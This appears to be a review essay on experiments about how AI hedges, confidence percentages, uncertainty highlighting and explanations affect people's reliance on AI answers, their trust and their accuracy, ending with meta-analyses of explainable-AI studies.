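In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers based on Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong. Everyone could search the web.

In two of the groups with AI, half the answers began with a hedge. The researchers chose these answers at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

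| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in its answers (1 to 5) | Intention to use it (1 to 5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | – | – | 74.2% |
| No hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 3.36 | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 | 72.8% |

The figure of 58.4% shows how often people without AI happened to reach the same answer.

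First-person hedges clearly made participants agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement, confidence or accuracy, only in how much they wanted to use the system. That difference fits Gaertig and Simmons's earlier finding that people think less of advisers who say they are "not sure". When asked why the AI expressed doubt, 20.7% of people who saw first-person hedges mentioned limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones.

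An exploratory analysis compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group:

| Type of hedge | Right answers accepted, without and with hedge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% and 89.2% | 56.4% and 48.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% and 83.1% | 67.2% and 52.0% |

Here impersonal hedges had more effect on the answers they were attached to than first-person hedges did, possibly because first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. People who never saw a hedge accepted about 67% of wrong answers. People who saw impersonal hedges accepted unhedged wrong answers at the same rate, but those who saw first-person hedges accepted only 56% of them. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different statistical models.

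Both kinds of hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, even though the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. This is probably because the hedges prompted people to check, and a search is more likely to change someone's mind about a wrong answer than about a right one. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones.

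In this experiment, people without the AI were more accurate than those who had it, even when its answers included hedges. This was because the AI was wrong half the time and nearly everyone without it searched the web instead. Microsoft now includes first-person hedges among its design examples for AI products, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

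### Models that rarely hedged

Chatbot users of the time seldom saw such hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, all released by late 2023, 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked for reasoning or a statement of certainty, 20% of answers sounded sure and 14% sounded unsure. The wording was somewhat informative, since 47% of the answers that sounded sure were wrong, compared with 68% of those that sounded unsure.

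These figures are too old to describe current chatbots, but the suspected cause may still affect them. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a program trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. Zhou and colleagues tested one such program on the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the ratings used to train it, hedges were slightly more common in the answers that people had rejected. A chatbot trained this way would learn to avoid expressing doubt.

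Leaving out a hedge also affects how people read an answer. In one experiment, 25 people saw the openings of answers to hard questions about capitals and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on about 90% of the answers that sounded sure and about 10% of those that sounded unsure. Plain statements such as "The answer is" were also relied on about 90% of the time.

In a longer game of 50 rounds, people won a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look up the answer instead. They learned the result after each round. The game had three versions, with 25 players each. In the first, the AI always sounded sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. The other two each included five misleading answers among the first 20.

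| Version of the game | Good decisions in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers sounded sure | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers sounded unsure | 66% | 98% |

Players of the first version made good decisions 97% of the time. Needless hedges did no lasting harm, but after the AI gave a few confident wrong answers, players kept making worse decisions even once its wording had become perfectly accurate. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. No real chatbot's hedges are as accurate as those in the first version, and the players had almost no other information to base their decisions on.

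The effect of a phrase can also depend on the chatbot using it. A follow-up study, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), found that people relied less on answers with moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's" when the AI usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded doubtful. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" slightly increased reliance on answers with the same phrase.

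### What models know and what users think they know

A model that sounds sure of everything may still assign a lower internal probability to its less reliable answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of this information reaches users. In its two main experiments, 301 people read AI answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

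The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities in two ways. Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose someone gives half the answers a 90% chance of being right, and 70% of these are right. They give the other half a 60% chance, and 50% of these are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

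Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The user described earlier, who gives every answer a 60% chance when 60% of them are right, has no calibration error but a discrimination of 0.5.

| Model and whose confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
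| GPT-3.5: the model's own | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5: users, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5: users, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2: the model's own | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2: users, ordinary explanations | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| PaLM 2: users, matched wording | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini: the model's own | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini: users, ordinary explanations | 0.17 | 0.59 |
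| GPT-4o mini: users, matched wording | 0.11 | 0.69 |

People who read ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well.

For the rows on matched wording, the researchers had the models write versions of each explanation that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose as the wording became more certain. Participants saw these versions regardless of the model's actual confidence. Afterwards, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched that confidence, to simulate a chatbot whose words reflected its internal probabilities. In these ratings, users recovered a good part of the information they had been missing.

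The improvement is probably overstated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to give the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gives a discrimination of about 0.65 rather than 0.69, which is still better than the 0.59 people achieved with ordinary explanations.

The hedged explanations differed in content as well as tone, because the prompt asked the model to explain why it was unsure. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. Its hedged explanation raised the possibility that the carts were moving in different directions, which is impossible when they are stuck together. Some readers may have responded to bad arguments like this one rather than to the words "not sure".

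People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in those with short ones than in a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) than with bare statements (0.57). Surrounding a hedge with several paragraphs of explanation may therefore weaken it.

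People judged the AI better when its wording matched its confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one. They answered after seeing the AI's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

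### One signal on one answer

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on these displays, with 5,151 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and answer. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. For example, the wrong answer about the plant was to water it every day and place it in direct sunlight.

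Some people saw only the answer. The others also saw one of five indicators:

- a label saying that confidence was high or low;
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble;
- a confidence figure of 85% or 30%;
- icons showing the answer's sources;
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check.

People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers shown with a high-confidence label or percentage averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence one averaged 3.62. The difference is reliable but small. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so people could barely tell whether the answer was correct, and the confidence signal affected their ratings about as much as correctness did.

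The type of indicator had a tiny effect on trust. Trust was slightly higher with simple labels and source icons than with percentages (d = 0.13 and 0.16). These comparisons are little help in judging whether stated doubt matters, because the average for each confidence format combines people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence, and the two effects partly cancel out. The plain source icons had no low-confidence version to lower their average.

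Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. The differences between indicators disappeared, while correctness now had a very large effect (d = 1.94). People have little reason to use an indicator once they know whether the answer is right. Because the question was about trusting the chatbot's responses in general, the result also suggests that the indicators had little lasting effect on trust.

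Warren and colleagues also measured how much trust changed when people learned whether the AI's answer was right. It rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Across all answers, it fell by 0.57 among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The effect of the signal also depended slightly on whether the answer was right (p = 0.025). The researchers conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that developers should err towards caution.

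This conclusion is plausible, but a larger fall in trust does not mean that people ended up trusting the AI less. High-confidence signals made answers look better at first, so trust may have fallen from a higher starting point. The game with questions about capitals was far smaller, but it is more direct evidence of lasting harm because it recorded people's later decisions.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right, so a wrong drug dose was as likely to carry the 85% figure as a correct one. The experiment therefore could not show whether people benefit from an accurate signal. However, the effects of correctness and stated confidence on perceived accuracy appeared to add together. On that basis, a rough estimate is that giving every right answer high confidence and every wrong one low confidence would widen the gap in perceived accuracy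 between them from about 0.15 points to about 0.3.

That is still a small gap on a five-point scale. People may respond more strongly after many answers, as they learn how reliable a signal is, or when they have to act on an answer. They may also need the figure explained, since people the same researchers interviewed disagreed about what "85% confident" meant.

### Doubt about an answer, a step or a word

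A single confidence percentage can hide that one part of a chatbot's answer is less certain than the rest. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed displays help. Its 192 participants were given eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and could open links or search the web.

One group saw no uncertainty display. A second saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that connected the main claim to the points for and against it, with a separate uncertainty score for each, which the researchers call relation-level uncertainty. The fourth saw individual words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty when it generated them.

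| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each point in the argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, and by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that such cues reassure people. If a few words are red, the rest may look safe. The shading is also an imperfect guide to errors, because a model can assign similar probabilities to two harmless synonyms and a high probability to a false number. The increase in agreement only just reached significance in a study with many outcomes, so the evidence for it is modest.

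Other experiments on highlighting have also had mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite one in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. In another, answers were easier to check and people trusted them more when the highlighting was based on how factual each part was.

The bar for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not clearly change what they accepted. The lower confidence may have been an improvement, since people who rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 were right only about two-thirds of the time.

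The diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers too, but they checked outside sources less. They opened links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers think people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. However, the diagram also gave points for and against the answer, and these may have satisfied people more than the figures did.

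People who saw the diagram were better at choosing which answers to check. They searched the web for about 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while the group with no display showed no clear difference. The diagram group's own answers were no more accurate as a result, perhaps because the questions were hard to answer even with a search. The researchers also left the AI's confidence figures largely as the models produced them, and such figures are often too high.

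### When doubt falls on the wrong answers

A hedge can lower trust selectively if it appears more often on wrong answers and people respond to it. Suppose people accept a share *u* of unhedged answers and a smaller share *h* of hedged ones, and don't check anything. If the chatbot hedges a share *w* of its wrong answers and *r* of its right ones, the gap between the acceptance of right and wrong answers is

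(*u* − *h*)(*w* − *r*).

For example, suppose people accept 90% of unhedged answers and 50% of hedged ones. If the chatbot hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, people accept 82% of the right answers and 66% of the wrong ones, a gap of 16 points.

The gap disappears if the chatbot hedges right and wrong answers equally often, however strongly people react to the hedging. A general warning does this in the extreme, because it appears on every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, risk warnings lowered every measure of trust in AI health information but did not change how confident people were in their decisions about relying on it. Such warnings may be justified if people trust a system too much, but they can't show which answers to doubt.

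The gap also disappears if people ignore the hedges, which they may learn to do when a chatbot's confidence proves unreliable. The players who saw five confident errors did not make full use of the wording over the next 30 rounds, even though it was accurate.

Checking is the other way users can learn to reject wrong answers and keep right ones. It can work even when the hedges are random, as they were in the medical experiment with "I'm not sure, but". The user needs a source that can settle the question and must be able to understand it. Someone who sees a hedge on the grant deadline can call the agency, and loses only a few minutes if the date was right. But a hedge on a difficult physics answer may lead someone to correctly suspect a mistake without being able to find a better answer.

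## Experiments that compare explanations with uncertainty

To find out whether explanations or confidence scores help more, researchers have given both to people working on the same task. An explanation may help people correct a doubtful answer, or it may persuade them to stop doubting it. The first experiments used classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, before chatbots were common.

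### Guessing incomes with a classifier

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether Americans in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, made their own prediction, and then chose whether to submit it or the AI's. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one.

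The first experiment had 72 participants. Half of them saw a statement of the AI's confidence, such as that it was right eight times out of ten about similar people. These figures matched the AI's real accuracy well. Participants who saw them switched to the AI's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched about equally often whether or not the AI was likely to be right. This difference between the groups was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). It also appeared in a version where participants had to choose whether to hand the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction.

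In the second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers hoped that people could tell from the chart when the AI was unsure, because no fact would stand out. But they switched no more often than nine people who had seen only the prediction (p = 0.66), and they did not switch more when the AI was more likely to be right. Nine people are too few to show that explanations have no effect, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning people to the displays at random.

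Neither display made people's final predictions significantly more accurate. People used the confidence scores sensibly, but they rarely disagreed with the AI when it was confident, so switching to its answer more often in those cases changed few predictions.

A low confidence score from the AI could help only people who had better information than it did. With two possible answers, an accurate score never falls below 50%, because the AI would otherwise have chosen the other answer. Someone with no information of their own should therefore follow the AI even at 55%. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence, and the cases that were hard for it were hard for them too. In one version, the researchers withheld marital status from the AI and told participants that they had information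 it lacked, but this made little difference.

### Adding an explanation to a confidence score

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) criticized earlier evidence for explanations because it came from tasks where the AI was much more accurate than its users. In such tasks, anything that makes people follow the AI will improve their results. For example, in Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

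Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people in each group passed the screening and finished. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, it was a sentence or two written by a person.

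On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89% when people saw the AI's answer and confidence. It was 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on book reviews or the LSAT either.

These averages combine effects in opposite directions. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on beer reviews and the LSAT but raised their accuracy on book reviews by about five points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were so obvious that people learned to ignore it.

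The researchers also used the AI's confidence to decide what to explain. When the AI was confident, the display highlighted only evidence for its answer. When it was less confident, the display also highlighted evidence for the alternative, similar to the arguments for and against that Palod and colleagues later tested. People agreed with the AI less often on its low-confidence answers, but their final answers were no more accurate, even when a person had chosen the highlights.

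The mix of right and wrong answers helps explain why. Of the 50 reviews in each set, the AI was right about 24 of the 25 it was most confident about, and 18 of the other 25. Its confidence was therefore informative, but someone who rejected every doubtful answer would have lost 18 right answers to correct seven wrong ones. The warning could help only people who could tell which doubtful answers were wrong by reading the review.

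Every group in this experiment that saw an explanation also saw a confidence score, so the results show what an explanation adds to a score, but not which works better alone.

### Visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues compared explanations with uncertainty directly in a study of 27 people. Participants solved puzzles in which they saw a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing and chose which of eight panels completed the pattern. The explanation was either a few lines of text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had most affected the prediction of DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles. Explanations raised confidence but not accuracy.

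The explanations did not help people separate good predictions from bad ones. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was about 34% both before and after they saw the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 65% to 62%, a change that could easily be due to chance. People's confidence in their own first answer better predicted whether they would adopt the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had been least sure of their own and 36% if most sure.

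For a larger comparison, the researchers divided 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten hard puzzles. The AI was right about six of the ten. These were the groups' final scores:

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% |
| AI's answer only | 53.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% |
| Answer and written explanation | 57.0% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% |

Seeing the AI's answer more than doubled accuracy, and none of the additions raised it significantly further. Even the best group scored no higher than the 60% people would have got by copying the AI every time.

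The displays differed more in how people handled errors. People who saw written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but recovered from 16.2% of its errors, or 13 out of 80. People who saw probabilities accepted fewer of its right answers (75.8%) but recovered from more of its errors (37.5%, or 30 out of 80). The probabilities may have helped because they covered all eight options. If the AI gives 35% to one panel and 30% to another, a person learns that the answer is doubtful and which alternative to examine.

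The evidence for this difference is weaker than it first appeared. The first version of the paper reported that error recovery differed across the displays with p < 0.001, but it gave the same test statistic as for accuracy, probably by mistake. In the revised version, the difference is just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). A real difference is still quite possible, since the gap is large and the groups were small.

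A more serious problem is that the groups did not see the same AI. Claude supplied the answers shown with written explanations, while DCNet supplied those shown with probabilities. The researchers also chose the puzzles for each display separately, so that each model would get six right and four wrong. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to correct than DCNet's. The researchers therefore can't separate the effect of a display from the effects of its model and puzzles.

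The researchers also calculated how accuracy would have changed if a computer had used the probabilities to choose between the AI's answer and the person's. The computer would use the AI's answer whenever the AI's top choice led the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise keep the person's answer. This rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5% for the 20 people who had seen the probabilities. The researchers set the ten-point threshold before looking at people's performance, but they did not test the rule on new participants. If the result holds up, the probabilities contained useful information that people did not use.

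### Logic questions

The order reversed when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people, in groups of 20, ten LSAT questions each. The AI again answered six of them correctly. GPT-5 supplied both the written explanations and the probabilities, so the comparison is cleaner than in the puzzles. Another group saw explanations written by people, taken from the study by Bansal and colleagues.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Accuracy | Trust (1 to 5) |
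|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | – |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| Answer and human explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

People who saw the AI's explanations accepted the most correct answers and recovered from the most errors. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was 60% accurate. Their accuracy was 25.5 percentage points higher than that of people who saw probabilities, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 16 to 35 points. The true interval is probably wider because each person answered ten questions, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

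Their advantage in correcting the AI's wrong answers is less certain. They corrected 38 of 80, which is less than half, while people shown probabilities corrected 28 of 80. This difference could be due to chance.

Cohen and colleagues first released this work as *The Persuasion Paradox*, which argued that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. That claim fits the results from the 27 people who solved visual puzzles, but the LSAT results in the same paper contradict it. The revised version, which has a different title, drops the general claim and concludes that no form of support was best on both tasks.

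The first version also argued that trust ratings poorly predict performance. Yet in both of the larger experiments, the display with the highest average trust rating also had the highest accuracy. For the puzzles, this was the display of probabilities, with a trust rating of 4.54 out of 5 compared with 3.95 for written explanations, although that difference was not significant.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

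One possible reason is that some explanations are harder to check than others. A logic question and an argument about it are both text, so if the explanation states that an option contradicts the second sentence of the passage, the reader can look at that sentence. A verbal explanation of a visual pattern takes more work to check, because the reader has to turn phrases about rotating or multiplying shapes back into pictures and compare them with the grid. The written directions in the maze experiments had the same drawback.

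The human explanations fit this hypothesis poorly. They were also verbal and about logic questions, but people who saw them reached only 55.5%. The way they were written may matter. Bansal and colleagues shortened explanations of the right answers from a preparation book, then wrote a supporting argument for each wrong answer in the same tone. They wanted the wrong answers to sound as well supported as the right ones, which would make it hard for readers to tell them apart.

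For the LSAT questions, the researchers asked GPT-5 to comment briefly on each of the four options and how it related to the argument, and they showed its output unedited. For the visual puzzles, Claude explained only the option it considered best. Comments on every option may help readers find a better answer when the AI's choice is wrong, so the LSAT explanations may have worked partly because they covered the alternatives.

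The probabilities also differed between the tasks. DCNet often spread its probabilities across several panels, whereas GPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Nobody adjusted either set to match the model's real accuracy. People may have done badly with probabilities on the LSAT because GPT-5's were misleading. If so, more accurate probabilities could narrow the gap.

An experiment could test these possibilities by using the same model and questions for every display. Some people could see comments on all the options, and others a comment on only the AI's choice. The experiment could separately vary whether the probabilities were accurate. If explanations help by letting people check the answer, one drawn on the visual puzzle should work better than the same explanation in words.

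### Showing both together

A product can show both an explanation and a confidence score. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to consider eight claims, such as that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false. Participants decided whether to use its verdict or do more research, and could open two documents the verdict was based on.

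Everyone saw a certainty percentage. One group also read an explanation of the AI's verdict. Another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, which pointed to places where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. Half the verdicts were wrong.

| Shown with the certainty percentage | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
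| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong, and did not change trust, but they reduced how many documents people opened. Some participants seem to have read the explanation as a summary of the evidence, and this experiment found no clear harm from this. People used wrong verdicts least often when the explanation covered the uncertainty, but the difference could be chance, and some people found these explanations confusing.

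The certainty percentages reflected how evenly the model's probabilities were spread between the two verdicts, not the chance that the chosen verdict was right. For example, the AI called the windmill claim false with "31% certainty", although a 31% chance of being right about a true-or-false question would mean that the opposite verdict was more likely. The researchers also balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so the percentages could not help people tell which verdicts were right. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

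Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the AI to reach the opposite decision, seemed to help people in an experiment on loan applications. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided whether to approve eight loans. Most saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy, either alone or with one of four styles of explanation. High confidence made people follow the AI more often. Counterfactual explanations improved participants' accuracy and made them follow correct predictions more often, even though they found these explanations harder to understand.

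This result needs to be replicated. Cau and Spano expected feature-importance explanations to help most, but those did not improve accuracy. Because they tested four styles and the counterfactual style did well instead, chance is a more likely explanation than it would be for a single planned comparison. The counterfactual style could still plausibly help, because it makes the reader consider the opposite answer, as comments on every LSAT option do.

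In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians judged whether ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They worked first alone and then with an AI that was right 81% of the time. In later stages the system added the probability of each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and then areas of high and low confidence within the image. When the AI's confidence was high, clinicians trusted it more but relied on it too much and made less accurate diagnoses. When its confidence was low, they agreed with it less and took longer. Every clinician saw the displays in the same order, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of an added display from the effects of practice or fatigue.

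Explanations and uncertainty may also have opposite effects on how people feel. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 hospital professionals used an AI to plan nurses' shifts. They reported more trust in its suggestions, and more willingness to act on them, when they saw explanations. Adding a display of uncertainty made them significantly less confident in their decisions, which was an improvement only if they had been overconfident before.

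An explanation may also weaken the effect of a percentage printed below the answer. Confident wording made people report fewer errors in *Critical or Compliant?*, and long explanations made people surer of answers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

People who see both an explanation and a confidence score may pay little attention to either if they have something better to go on. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 matches. Teams agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. They were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the suggestions and 81.7% afterwards.

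Gor and colleagues used video recordings to work out why teams revised their answers. Agreement between the AI systems accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%. When teams relied on confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time, though this figure comes from few decisions. Different developers built the systems, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. On a question about the periodic table, an arithmetic mistake led one system to give the wrong element with 93% confidence, while the other gave the right one with 87%.

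Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Players were also drawn to explanations that quoted the question or repeated its wording, though other features better predicted a right answer. But a citation could help players overrule a misleading confidence score. On one question, one system agreed with the team's answer at 95% confidence and another disagreed at 80%. The players read both explanations, decided the second system's citation was better grounded in the question, and switched to its correct answer.

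## What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Heterogeneity means the results differ more than chance would explain, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular case.

Researchers have pooled mainly studies of explanations. Most of the AI systems in those studies sorted cases into categories or made predictions, and few were chatbots.

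### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, narrowed 1,305 records to 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the body of the paper. "Weak" is the more usual word, since a correlation of this size accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. But it isn't negligible, because in an experiment that gave half the participants an explanation, it would correspond to a gap in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on a typical seven-point scale.

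About 78% of the variation in the studies' results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from the paper's figures puts most of the true correlations between 0 and 0.4, so in some settings explainability is barely correlated with trust.

The average is also hard to interpret. If researchers assign explanations at random, a correlation shows that the explanations changed people's trust. If they ask users of an app how understandable it is and how much they trust it, the same correlation could arise because people who already trust the app assume they understand it, or because good design improves both ratings. A developer can't tell from a figure pooled across different study designs how much trust an explanation would add. Atf and Lewis also say they excluded qualitative studies, yet they list 30 that measured trust qualitatively, and it is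 unclear how those could contribute to a correlation.

### Explanations and decisions

Two other meta-analyses cover how well people decide. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found only nine usable articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, University of Bamberg, 2026) includes 27 articles containing 33 studies. "XAI" is short for explainable AI.

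Both analyses included only experiments in which each person saw one display, because people who try several displays in turn improve with practice. Haag also left out experiments in which people guessed what the AI would predict, since someone can be good at that without making better decisions.

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | People | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
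| Explained AI, compared with no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 5,083 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained AI, compared with no AI | Haag | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI, compared with AI alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 999 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Explained AI, compared with AI alone | Haag | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The gains are in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a gain of 0.52 is about eight points and a gain of 0.09 is a little over one. Most of the benefit of an AI that explains its answers therefore seems to come from the answers rather than the explanations.

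Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect of adding explanations in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so they could not rule out large gains or large losses in particular settings. Haag's larger collection was more consistent. After removing five unusual results out of 68, Haag found little heterogeneity, and the average gain over AI alone was still only 0.10. But removing extreme results makes the rest look more alike, and those five could come from the settings where explanations matter most.

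### Study quality and types of explanation

Haag rated how likely each study's methods were to bias its results. Common problems were unclear random assignment, dropping participants after the experiment began, and possible selective reporting. Haag judged the risk of bias to be low in 17 studies, of some concern in 12 and high in four. The table shows the gain from adding explanations to the AI's answer, first by risk of bias and then by type of explanation.

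| Group of results | Gain over AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Showing which features mattered | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Showing similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Accuracy gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the average gain falls to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. The evidence that explanations improve accuracy at all therefore depends partly on the studies most likely to be biased.

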